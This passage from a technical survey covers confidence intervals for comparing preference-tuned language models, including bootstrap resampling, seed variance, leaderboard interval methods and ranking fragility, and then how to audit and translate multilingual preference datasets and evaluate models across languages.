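| 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | +1 |
| 6 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | +0.5 |

DPO wins 43.75% of its comparisons and SimPO 62.5%, so SimPO leads by 18.75 points. In one resample, the computer draws prompts 5, 2, 8, 2, 7, 4, 1 and 2, so prompt 2 counts three times and prompts 3 and 6 are left out. SimPO's score minus DPO's on these prompts is +1, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which add up to 2.5. Dividing by eight gives SimPO a lead of 31.25 points. In another resample, of prompts 4, 6, 3, 1, 6, 7, 8 and 4, DPO leads by 12.5 points.

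This example is small enough to work out the exact distribution of all possible resamples. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution are −12.5 and +50 points. This interval is too narrow. A t interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating spread from only eight values, runs from −26 to +63 points. The percentile bootstrap needs a reasonably large sample, and Wang treats the normal approximation as safe from roughly 100 questions.

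### The number of resamples and the bootstrap seed

Using more resamples brings the computed limits closer to those that infinitely many resamples would give, but adds no information about the models. If the bootstrap distribution is roughly normal, each limit varies between bootstrap seeds with a standard deviation of about $2.7/\sqrt{B}$ standard errors, where $B$ is the number of resamples. For a standard error of 1.5 points, this standard deviation is 0.4 points with 100 resamples, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 10,000. Since resampling stored scores takes seconds, there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000 resamples.

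In the eight-prompt example, the bootstrap seed can change the lower limit of the interval. Of all possible resamples, 2.42% fall below −12.5 points, just under the 2.5% cut-off. With 10,000 resamples, about three bootstrap seeds in ten would by chance put more than 2.5% there, moving the lower limit from −12.5 to −18.75. On a test with hundreds of prompts, the steps between possible values are too small to notice. If a conclusion changes with the bootstrap seed, the interval ends very close to zero, and choosing a convenient seed doesn't strengthen the evidence.

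### When BCa or a plain formula is better

The percentile method works well when the resampled differences are spread evenly around the observed one. If their distribution is lopsided, the BCa bootstrap ("bias-corrected and accelerated") reads off different percentiles. It uses two numbers. The bias correction $z_0$ is the normal score of the share of resamples that fall below the observed result. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness, which the computer estimates by leaving out each prompt in turn. The percentile for a limit is then

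$$\Phi\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is −1.96 for the lower limit and +1.96 for the upper one. If both numbers are zero, this gives back 2.5% and 97.5%. If 54% of the resamples fall below the observed result, $z_0$ is 0.10, and with $a=0.02$ BCa takes the 4.5th and 98.8th percentiles.

The BCa correction matters for skewed results, such as a ratio of two averages or a mean that depends on a few extreme scores. It changes almost nothing for a difference in win rates on 500 prompts. BCa needs more resamples because it can use percentiles further into the tail.

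An ordinary average doesn't need a bootstrap. Wang shows algebraically that resampling prompts gives the same variance as the usual formula. For the earlier example of 60 wins against 45 on 500 prompts, either method gives an interval of about −1 to 7 points for the 3-point lead. The bootstrap is useful for scores that have no simple variance formula, such as AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, which comes from a fitted regression. The script must then refit the regression on every resample.

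For rare outcomes a formula is actually safer. If none of 500 answers is harmful, every resample also contains no harmful answers, and the bootstrapped interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for a share $p$ out of $n$ avoids this:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z=1.96$, Wilson's formula gives 0% to 0.8% for the harmful answers. The difference between the Wilson and bootstrapped intervals is smaller but still visible when events are uncommon rather than very rare. In an experiment by Afrin and Shihab, a rule for choosing among sampled answers found a correct one for 7.5% of 120 mathematics problems. Their bootstrapped interval is 3.3% to 12.5%, while Wilson's formula gives 4.0% to 13.6%.

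Wang notes that leading tests for AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100, which means a standard error of at least 5 percentage points for a model that solves half of them. Some researchers may accept such sizes because the tasks are hard to guess, but once models solve some tasks and fail others, these tests are as noisy as other tests of the same size. Wang grants that one solution to an important open problem would be convincing by itself.

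### Resampling answers as if they were prompts

A common mistake is to pool the answers to all prompts and resample them individually. For the earlier model that wins half its comparisons, with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, this gives a standard error of 0.56 points instead of 1.4, so the interval is two and a half times too narrow. As the number of answers per prompt grows, the width of this interval shrinks towards zero, even though the test still has only 500 prompts.

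The opposite mistake is to draw prompts and then resample the generations within each one. Drawing whole rows is enough, because the prompt averages already contain the generation noise and a second draw adds it again. In the earlier paired example, with 500 prompts and four generations each, the second draw would raise the standard error from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

Some papers run the test several times on the same prompts with new sampling seeds and report the standard deviation of the average scores. This omits prompt variance, and Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's error bars for this reason. It also measures generation noise imprecisely. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five averages had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the spread of scores within each question.

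### Adding training seeds

As Wang points out, the per-question estimate doesn't work for training seeds, because one seed affects all of a model's answers. Seed variance has to be estimated from the averages of separately trained models.

If each method has many trained models, the bootstrap can include them by drawing at two levels:

1. Draw each method's training runs with replacement. If the runs come in pairs with the same data order, draw the pairs.
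2. Draw one list of prompts with replacement and use it for every drawn run of both methods.
3. Average over the drawn runs and prompts, take the difference, and repeat.

Every run must use the same list of resampled prompts because every model answered the same prompts. Drawing a separate list for each run would average away part of the prompt variance.

With fewer than about ten runs per method, it is better to bootstrap the prompts only and add the seed part by formula:

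$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{prompt}}^2+\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the methods' run averages, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of runs. Suppose the prompt-only standard error is 1.2 points and the seed standard deviation is 1.4 points for each method. Two designs collect the same number of answers. In the first, five models per method answer each prompt once. In the second, one model per method answers each prompt five times.

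| Runs per method | Prompt-only standard error | Total standard error | Prompt-only interval for a 3-point lead | Full interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 5.4 | −1.5 to 7.5 |

The lead holds up in only one of the two experiments, and a reader who sees only the prompt-only interval can't tell which one. When each method is run only once, even the 1.4 has to come from another experiment.

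The formula gives slightly wide intervals because the run averages contain some generation noise that the prompt bootstrap already counts. The two-level bootstrap counts that noise about three times, through the prompts, the runs and their combination. This overcounting matters mainly when the answers are very noisy and the real seed variance is small.

Averaging over many seeds does not by itself include seed variance in a bootstrapped confidence interval. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), a study of pretraining, trained ten models per condition. For each of 1,000 resamples, it drew one sample of test examples, scored every method on it and averaged the scores over the ten seeds. It did not resample the seeds, so its intervals apply only to those particular models. On a test of tracking objects through a story, the ten baseline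 runs had a standard error of 1.18 points. If a second method's runs vary as much, seeds add about 1.7 points to the standard error of the difference, which the intervals omit. The study also picked each run's best checkpoint separately for every task, using the task's own scores, and kept that choice in all the resamples, so the intervals also omit the effect of chance on the selection.

### Why three seeds are too few to bootstrap

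Afrin and Shihab used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on prompts over which several judges disagreed and, separately, on random prompts. Across three paired seeds, training on the disagreement prompts raised the score from a separate judge by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 compared with training on random prompts.

Three values allow only ten distinct resamples. The smallest possible average comes from drawing 0.002 three times, which happens with probability $1/27$, or 3.7%. Because that is more than 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile is the lowest value, and by the same reasoning the 97.5th is the highest. The "95% interval" would be 0.002 to 0.035, which excludes zero, but so would the interval for any three seeds whose values have the same sign.

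If results scatter symmetrically around the true effect, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so this interval contains the true effect in only 75% of experiments. For normally distributed results, coverage is roughly 84% with five seeds and 90% with ten. Part of the shortfall arises because the bootstrap measures spread around the sample's own mean, in effect dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$. With three seeds, this makes the standard error 18% too small (here, 0.0087 instead of 0.0107). BCa can't correct this, because the tails contain no further values for it to use.

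A t interval does better because it multiplies the standard error by 4.30 for three pairs of runs, where a large sample would need only 1.96. Afrin and Shihab's interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069. If the runs aren't paired, Welch's test gives the corresponding interval. An exact alternative is to flip the signs of the paired differences in every possible way and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With three seeds there are eight ways, and two are as extreme as the data, so the p-value is 0.25. That is the smallest p-value three seeds can give, and the test needs at least six seeds to go below 5%.

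All three pairs of models answered the same 120 prompts, so the t interval accounts for variation between seeds but not between prompts. Afrin and Shihab also ran a test that pooled the prompt-level results and got a p-value of 0.41, which implies a standard error of at least 0.028. They rightly treat that test as secondary, since it counts answers from the same model as independent. Even so, the prompts evidently caused more uncertainty than the seeds did. Putting 0.028 and 0.0107 into the formula above gives a total standard error of 0.030 and an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.08.

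### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

Two models' win rates can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Suppose one model wins 50% of its comparisons and another 56%, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their intervals are 46.1 to 53.9 and 52.1 to 59.9, which overlap. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, or 2.8 points, and the interval for the difference is 0.5 to 11.5, which excludes zero. With these standard errors, a gap of about 5.5 points is significant, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 7.8. If the models answered the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2 points and a gap of 3.9 is significant.

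In Afrin and Shihab's data, pairing more than halves the width of the interval for the difference between two rules for choosing among answers. The rules were right on 10.8% and 10.0% of the problems, with intervals about 11 points wide each. Treating the scores as independent would give an interval about 15 points wide for the difference, while the paired interval runs from −1.7 to 4.2 points. The paired interval includes zero but also allows a difference of four points.

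People also make the opposite mistake of only requiring a gap to exceed one model's margin of error. Wang cites Meta's report on Llama 3, where some unpaired intervals extend about 7 points either side. A gap between two models with intervals that wide has to exceed $\sqrt2\times7$, or about 10 points, and many of the gaps in the report are smaller than that.

### How leaderboards compute their intervals

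AlpacaEval calculates a standard error for each win rate with the plain formula, dividing the standard deviation of the 805 prompt scores by $\sqrt{805}$. AlpacaEval 2 scores each prompt with the judge's probability of preferring the model's answer instead of 0 or 1, which lowers the standard error a little. Each standard error describes one model against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, so a reader who uses them to compare a DPO model with a SimPO model loses the benefit of pairing. Wang makes a similar criticism of leaderboards that compare every model with one reference model. Bootstrapping the per-prompt differences between the two models' saved verdicts restores the benefit of pairing.

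Arena-Hard does use a bootstrap, but its original 2024 scoring script resamples individual entries when it should resample prompts. The judge reads each of the 500 pairs of answers twice, in both orders, and the script enters a decisive verdict three times to give it more weight. The script then draws 100 bootstrap samples by default, treating copies of one verdict as independent evidence. The published intervals look too narrow for 500 prompts. The interval given earlier for Meng and colleagues' DPO model is 4.5 points wide, whereas 500 independent wins and losses would give about 8.2. Ties and split verdicts justify some of the difference, though probably not all of it. Resampling prompts, with all of each prompt's entries kept together, would correct the calculation.

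Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of prompts. It scores language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the DPO loss, to people's votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) describes the details. A tie counts as one win and one loss, and a clear vote counts double so that every vote has the same total weight. Because only differences between scores matter, Chatbot Arena fixes the score of one reference model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114. To compute confidence intervals, it resamples the votes and refits the scores.

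Such an interval combines a model's results against all its opponents, so two models' intervals can overlap even when the models have met often enough to settle which is better. Only an interval for the difference between the two would show this. Resampling individual votes also treats votes by the same person as independent. None of the three leaderboards accounts for variation from the choice of judge or from training seeds, so a paper that uses AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard to compare training methods has to measure seed variation separately.

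### Rankings that a few votes can reverse

Huang and colleagues ask how few votes they would have to remove to change the top of a ranking. Trying every subset is impossible, so they estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, remove the most influential votes and refit the scores. Because they always refit, every reversal they report is real, though the method may miss others. Checking about 50,000 votes takes under three minutes on a laptop.

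In Chatbot Arena data, removing two of about 57,000 votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. Rankings based on human votes were not systematically more or less fragile than those based on model judges.

The result mostly means that the top two models were effectively tied. Even if only 1,000 votes had decided between them, chance would typically shift the lead by about 32 votes, so a confidence interval for the difference would have shown that a lead of two was not significant. A significant lead can also be surprisingly easy to erase. If two models meet in $N$ decisive votes, a lead becomes significant at about $1.96\sqrt N$ votes, and removing that many of the leader's wins erases it. That is a share of $1.96/\sqrt N$, or 6.9% of 805 votes and 0.8% of 57,000. With a large dataset, a lead can therefore be significant even though removing less than 1% of the votes would erase it.

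Huang and colleagues found the rankings on MT-Bench notably more robust, and suggest that its expert voters and carefully written prompts are the reason. The size of the dataset may also explain part of the difference. MT-Bench has only a few thousand human votes and, by the same arithmetic, erasing a lead of the same statistical strength takes a larger share of the votes in a smaller dataset.

When each prompt gives one win or loss, the check only requires counting. In the example with 60 wins against 45, removing 16 of the 60 winning prompts reverses the lead. Reading the prompts that most strongly favour the winner can show whether they share a feature, such as a faulty baseline answer or a topic that also appeared in training.

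### Software

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that covers most of these calculations. The library takes a table with one row per answer, listing the prompt, model, score and generation number. Its `compare` function returns a paired test and a bootstrapped interval for the difference. `cluster_ci` resamples whole prompts with all their generations, and `ci` offers percentile, BCa and Wilson intervals. Chandrahas describes no function that resamples training seeds and prompts together, so users have to add the seed resampling themselves.

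Chandrahas checked the bootstrap on 200 simulated datasets. With so few, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the check would catch a serious bug but not reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 92%.

As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. The tests were unpaired because only the overall scores were public. Each of the three gaps has a corrected p-value of 0.065. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired test would reduce their standard errors by a factor of about 1.4, which would probably make all three significant.

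The other five gaps all have the same corrected p-value, 0.0036. A p-value from $B$ resamples can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$. With 9,999 resamples that minimum is 1/10,000, and 0.0036 is exactly 36 times it. These p-values are therefore upper limits set by the number of resamples, and they can't be used to tell which of the five gaps has the strongest evidence.

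## Finding out which languages a preference dataset covers

Resampling or retraining in English cannot show what would happen in another language, so readers need to know which languages the preference pairs are in to judge how far a result might extend. They can rarely tell this from the dataset's name and size.

### What the common datasets contain

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected Anthropic's HH-RLHF data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having crowdworkers talk to a model and choose between two answers. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to label the answers. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the four answers together for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

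NVIDIA's HelpSteer series uses human labels. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2-Preference are in English, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added 8,063 samples in 13 other languages. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people around the world to discuss their values and controversial topics with 21 models and rate the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

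| Dataset | Size | Languages | Who wrote the prompts | Who labelled the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | English | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | English | Six existing collections | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 pairs | English | Mostly ChatGPT users | Three to five people per pair |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 20% in 13 languages other than English | Chatbot users | Three to five people per pair |
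| PRISM | 27,172 prompts, 68,371 rated answers | 99% English | 1,500 participants | The same participants |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 choices among four answers | 66% in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi | The researchers and the annotators | 3,603 annotators |

The dataset sizes are given in different units. Someone who picks one answer out of four implicitly prefers it to the other three, so Community Alignment could yield about 700,000 preference pairs. Four scored answers can form six pairs, which would give UltraFeedback 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues count fewer, probably because tied scores don't make a pair.

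Published sizes for HH-RLHF differ. The table gives the figure from Zhang, Milli and colleagues. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 42,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness, while Cui and colleagues count 118,263 for helpfulness alone. These papers probably used different releases or subsets, so experimenters should report the exact files they used and the number of rows left after filtering.

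The label "English" also needs checking. Wang, Zeng and colleagues class UltraFeedback as English-only, but 20,000 of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Wang, Zeng and colleagues took all 8,063 of their own multilingual prompts from ShareGPT. Unless Cui and colleagues used a copy of ShareGPT with the other languages already removed, UltraFeedback probably contains some non-English prompts too.

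### How common English-only data is

Wang, Zeng and colleagues compare nine general-purpose preference datasets, seven of which contain only English. The exceptions are HelpSteer3-Preference and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from 2023 that Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe as mostly English and Spanish. The nine are a selection, so the proportion is only a rough guide to preference datasets in general.

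Röttger and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 safety datasets and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were exclusively in English, according to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026). Yong and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety. According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the review found that the gap between English and other languages was widening, and that even widely used languages such as Chinese or Spanish would be among those neglected. It also found that safety papers document their languages poorly.

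Both surveys cover safety work, much of which concerns testing, so their percentages don't apply directly to preference optimisation. The finding about documentation probably matters there, because when a paper names no language, readers can easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

### Auditing the text

An audit begins by running a language detector separately on the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Kirk and colleagues used a Python package called LangID, which recognises 97 languages. With the pairs in a pandas table, the whole count takes a few lines:

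```python
import langid

parts = ["prompt", "chosen", "rejected"]
for part in parts:
    pairs[part + "_lang"] = [langid.classify(t)[0] for t in pairs[part]]

print(pairs.groupby([p + "_lang" for p in parts]).size())
```

The output gives the number of pairs for every combination of languages, and some combinations change the meaning of the label:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What the label may record |
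|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Hindi | Hindi | Which answer is better |
| Hindi | Hindi | English | Which answer is in the user's language |
| English | German | German | Which translation is better |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues told their multilingual annotators to penalise answers in an unexpected language, so some of their labels may belong in the second row. The third row describes the dataset in *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025), where the prompts ask in English for a translation. Counting only the prompts would classify this dataset as English, while counting only the answers would miss that every instruction is in English.

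A detector like LangID gives one label to a whole text, so it misses mixtures such as an English instruction followed by a Spanish article. An experimenter can find these texts by removing code and web addresses, running the detector on each paragraph and listing every text with a substantial share in a second language. They deserve their own category, since mixing languages is normal for many people. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, point out that it is a common way of communicating in African settings.

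### Checking the detector

Language detectors can mislabel English text, as happened with PRISM. LangID labelled 627 of the dataset's 27,172 prompts (2.3%) and 656 of its 68,371 answers (1.0%) as something other than English. Kirk and colleagues checked the flagged texts and found that many were in English. LangID also labelled 43 answers as Latin, more than it labelled as Italian.

The number of flagged answers is another sign that the detector may have mislabelled some English prompts. PRISM has about 2.5 answers per prompt, so if all 627 flagged prompts had been in other languages and the models had replied in the same languages, the detector should have flagged around 1,580 answers. It flagged fewer than half that many, so either many of the prompts were English or the models often replied in English. PRISM's prompts average only 13 words, which gives a detector little text to judge from.

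A language detector's false positives matter most when a dataset is nearly all English. Suppose that 300 of 60,000 prompts are in other languages, and that a detector catches 95% of these but mislabels 1% of the English prompts. It will flag 285 non-English prompts and 597 English ones, so about two thirds of the flagged prompts are English. Reading a random 200 of the 882 flagged prompts corrects most of the error. If 65 of them are in another language, the estimated total is 287, with a 95% interval of about 230 to 345.

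The same arithmetic applies to checking labels in each language. Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in 12 European languages in which the chosen answer always refuses a harmful request. They used another detector, fastText, to remove texts in the wrong language, then checked 1,200 samples by hand and found that every chosen answer was a valid refusal. By Wilson's formula, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3% overall, or 3.7% in any single language if they checked 100 samples in each.

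### Counting pairs and people

Percentages can make a small sample look adequate, so an audit should report the number of pairs in each language. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part (about 2,430 pairs) and Indonesian makes up 2.1% (about 170 pairs).

Fewer of these pairs may be usable for training. Annotators could rate one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the dataset gives the rounded average of three judgements. An average of zero is a tie, and DPO can't use a pair without a chosen answer. Zero was the most common score in the multilingual part, whereas most judgements in the other parts showed a clear preference.

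This difference need not come from the languages. One company supplied the annotators for the multilingual part and another for the rest. The multilingual prompts also date from before April 2023, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that people may have asked the weaker chatbots of that time easier questions. Comparing the English and multilingual parts would therefore not separate the effect of language from the effects of annotators and difficulty.

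An audit should also list the annotators' countries separately from the languages. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Kirk and colleagues recruited them in English and required fluency in it, so the data contain many varieties of English and a wide range of opinions, but almost nothing in other languages. A model trained on PRISM might learn what an English-speaking participant in Mexico thinks about religion. The ratings wouldn't show whether the model's Spanish sounded natural, or how Mexicans who don't speak English would have rated the same answers.

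Country totals can hide how unevenly people are spread. In PRISM, 94% of the participants grouped under the Middle East are from Israel. HelpSteer3-Preference had over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but those totals cover the whole dataset, and the multilingual part is only a fifth of it.

Community Alignment's French data comes from France and its Portuguese data from Brazil, so the dataset can't show what French speakers in Senegal prefer. A difference between its French and Portuguese pairs could also come from the countries rather than the languages. The most useful table of a dataset's coverage has one row per language, with the number of prompts, pairs and annotators and the countries where those annotators live.

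### Translating whole pairs

The cheapest way to extend an English dataset is to machine-translate the prompt and both answers and keep the original label. This assumes that the better English answer is still better after translation. Translation can garble one answer more than the other, or remove the clumsy phrasing that led an annotator to reject one. It can also introduce "translationese", unnatural wording that follows the patterns of the original language.

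Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which researchers translated preference data with a large language model, because ordinary machine translation corrupted code, formulas and web addresses. After the researchers removed poor translations, 40,000 samples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Filtering can't make the content less English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday questions and found that their English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. In Hindi, some of the models gave more traditional answers. Translating the English answers into Hindi would not reproduce that difference.

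Translation also creates copies of the same prompts, so ten thousand pairs translated into 22 languages are still based on ten thousand prompts. If the English version of a prompt is in the training set and the Polish version is in the test set, the test prompt is no longer unseen. Krasnodębska and colleagues avoided this by keeping related samples in all 12 languages on the same side of the split.

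### Translating prompts and generating answers

A second approach is to translate only the prompts and have models answer in the target language. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) translated about 50,000 ShareGPT prompts into 22 languages and obtained two answers to each. Command, a mainly English model from the company Cohere, answered the English prompt, and they machine-translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the target language. A reward model then ranked the two answers.

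The translated answer lost 91% of the time, so a rule that always rejected it would reproduce 91% of the labels regardless of either answer's content. The translated answers also came from a different and less multilingual model, so the labels reflect differences between the two models as well as the effect of translation. The pairs suit Dang and colleagues' aim of steering the model away from translationese. But a model trained on them may win more comparisons by sounding less translated, without giving more helpful answers.

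To separate the two effects, the experimenters could also get an English answer from Command R+, translate it, and compare it with the answer the model wrote directly in the other language. Both answers would then come from the same model and differ only in whether they were translated.

Other researchers have used translation in the opposite way, in a method called LIDR, described in *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). A model translates its own English answers into another language, and these become the chosen answers, while the ones it wrote directly in that language become the rejected answers. This makes sense if the model is much better in English. Combining LIDR's pairs with Dang and colleagues' would reward translated text in one part of the data and penalise it in the other.

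Zhang, Liang and colleagues propose choosing among answers that the model wrote directly. For each prompt, their method samples 30 answers in English and uses the one most consistent with the rest as a reference. It also samples 30 answers in the other language, then labels the one closest to the reference as chosen and the one furthest from it as rejected. This is reasonable in mathematics, because a sum has the same result in every language. For open-ended questions, where the method measures closeness by comparing numerical representations of meaning, the label records agreement with the English reference. Good wedding advice in Hindi could be rejected because it differs from what the model would tell an American.

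Pokharel and colleagues took their pairs from translation research. The rejected answer is the raw machine translation, and the chosen answer is a version that a person has corrected. The preferences come from people, but they concern translation and can't teach a model which advice is more helpful. In one of the two published examples, the chosen and rejected German sentences are identical. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss are always equal for such a pair, so the model learns nothing from it. An audit should count identical pairs and remove them.

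### Collecting new judgements

If speakers of a language judge answers in that language, the dataset avoids translated labels, but the judgements still depend on which answers people see. When both answers in a pair are poor, the chosen one is only the less bad of the two, and when both express the same outlook, people can't express a preference for a different one.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model produced four English answers by ordinary sampling, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. They also used several methods, including DPO, to train models towards particular values on PRISM's prompts. Win rates stayed near 50% for models trained on the ordinary answers and reached about 70 to 90% for those trained on the more varied ones. The same GPT-4o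 judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so these win rates show what the models could learn from the pairs, not how people would rate the models.

Community Alignment uses the varied answers for this reason, and adds one ordinary answer from a Llama model to the first turn of every conversation. Votes on Chatbot Arena also count as new judgements. Experimenters who train on these votes need to audit them too, because visitors write their own prompts and so decide which languages the data contain.

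### Why researchers choose English

Cost is a serious reason for collecting preferences only in English. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. For 1,500 people, that comes to about £15,750, or 58 pence per prompt, before platform fees and the researchers' time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour. A team collecting equally large samples in ten languages would pay roughly ten times as much and need people who can check the work in each language. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 because human labelling was too slow and expensive even in English.

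Using the same data as earlier papers also makes results easier to compare. Replacing the labels in Meng and colleagues' experiment changed the scores by more than the gap between DPO and SimPO, and replacing the language could do the same. A team that trains a new loss on multilingual pairs can't compare its score with published UltraFeedback results, so it has to retrain every baseline. English data are a reasonable choice for testing whether one loss beats another under fixed conditions, and the answer holds for English.

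Researchers also trust automatic judges more in English, where they can read the answers and check the verdicts themselves. The evidence that judges are worse in other languages is fairly weak, at least for widely used ones. Dang and colleagues compared their reward model with GPT-4 Turbo on 512 pairs of answers per language. The two agreed on 87.9% of the English pairs and 87.3% of pairs across all 23 languages, with 84.4% for Turkish and 91.0% for Portuguese. However, agreement may have been easy because the answers again came from Command and Command R+, and both judges may simply have favoured the stronger model.

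Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested their GPT-4o judge on answers they had written or edited to express particular values. It identified the intended value in 80 to 91% of cases across English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. This is better evidence because the intended values were known in advance, but recognising a religious answer is easier than deciding which of two religious answers is more helpful. For languages with little text online, even this evidence is often missing, and a team that wants to include them has to pay for human judgements before it can trust an automatic judge.

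## Measuring results in several languages

A test in several languages needs everything an English test needs, plus a choice of languages, prompts in each of them, a check that the model answers in the right language, and evidence that the judge is reliable in those languages. A fault in any of these can be mistaken for an effect of training.

### Choosing the languages

Available tools often determine which languages a study covers. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) tested 17 languages because Perspective API, the classifier that scored the models' answers for toxicity, supports them. Dang and colleagues tested the 23 languages that their starting model, Aya 23, supports. Both choices are practical, but they favour languages in which the classifier or the model already works fairly well, so results in the languages left out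 may be worse.

In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali from the languages that had test data, to include languages with many, some and few resources and to vary the scripts and grammars. Studies described as multilingual often lack such a mix. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used language models as judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. Low-resource languages made up at least half of those studied in only eight papers, and no paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

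### Translated and original prompts

Dang and colleagues' main test uses 200 prompts from Dolly, an English collection, and excludes any that refer to particular cultures or places. The prompts were machine-translated, and professional annotators corrected only the Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish versions. If a model scores lower in Turkish than in Spanish, translation errors in the Turkish prompts may be part of the reason.

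Studies differ on whether machine-translated tests are reliable. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that translating MMLU automatically into Spanish caused errors in the models' answers and distorted the results. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) concluded that translated tests can be a reliable proxy for human preferences, though quality varied with the translation service and some answer options stayed in English or came out blank. Both can be true if bad translations lower every model's score by a similar amount. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested seven models on machine-translated and human-corrected versions of one test and found little difference in how the models compared with one another. Machine translation is therefore probably good enough for comparing DPO with SimPO in Turkish, but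 much less suitable for comparing results in Turkish with results in Spanish.

Prompts translated from English, however accurately, cover only what English speakers ask. Li and colleagues used a test with about 1,000 prompts. Professionals translated some of them, and people wrote others directly in each language to provoke toxic answers specific to its culture. The prompts written directly in each language can reveal problems that translated prompts would not, but they have no counterparts in other languages, so the two kinds need separate scores.

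### Checking the language of the answer

A model may reply in English to a question in Korean. Krasnodębska and colleagues measure this directly, as the share of answers in the language of the prompt. Lee and colleagues instead tell the judge to penalise answers in the wrong language. That penalty matches what users want, but it makes it hard to tell whether a model won because of the content of its answers or the language they were in.

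Suppose a model answers in the right language on 90% of prompts, wins half of those comparisons and loses all the others, for a win rate of 45%. If training makes it always use the right language and changes nothing else, its win rate rises to 50%. Readers who see only the win rate would think that training had improved the answers in other ways. A paper can prevent this mistake by also reporting the share of answers in the right language, or a second win rate for prompts on which both models used the right language. The second win rate covers a selected set of prompts, so it can help explain the main one but shouldn't replace it.

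The judge may also fail to apply the penalty. According to *Challenges and Recommendations*, Raju and colleagues noticed in 2024 that their judges tended to prefer English answers even when the user had asked for another language, and they rewrote the judges' instructions to prevent this. A language detector, with a hand check of the answers it flags, doesn't depend on whether the judge follows its instructions.

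### How accurate judges are in each language

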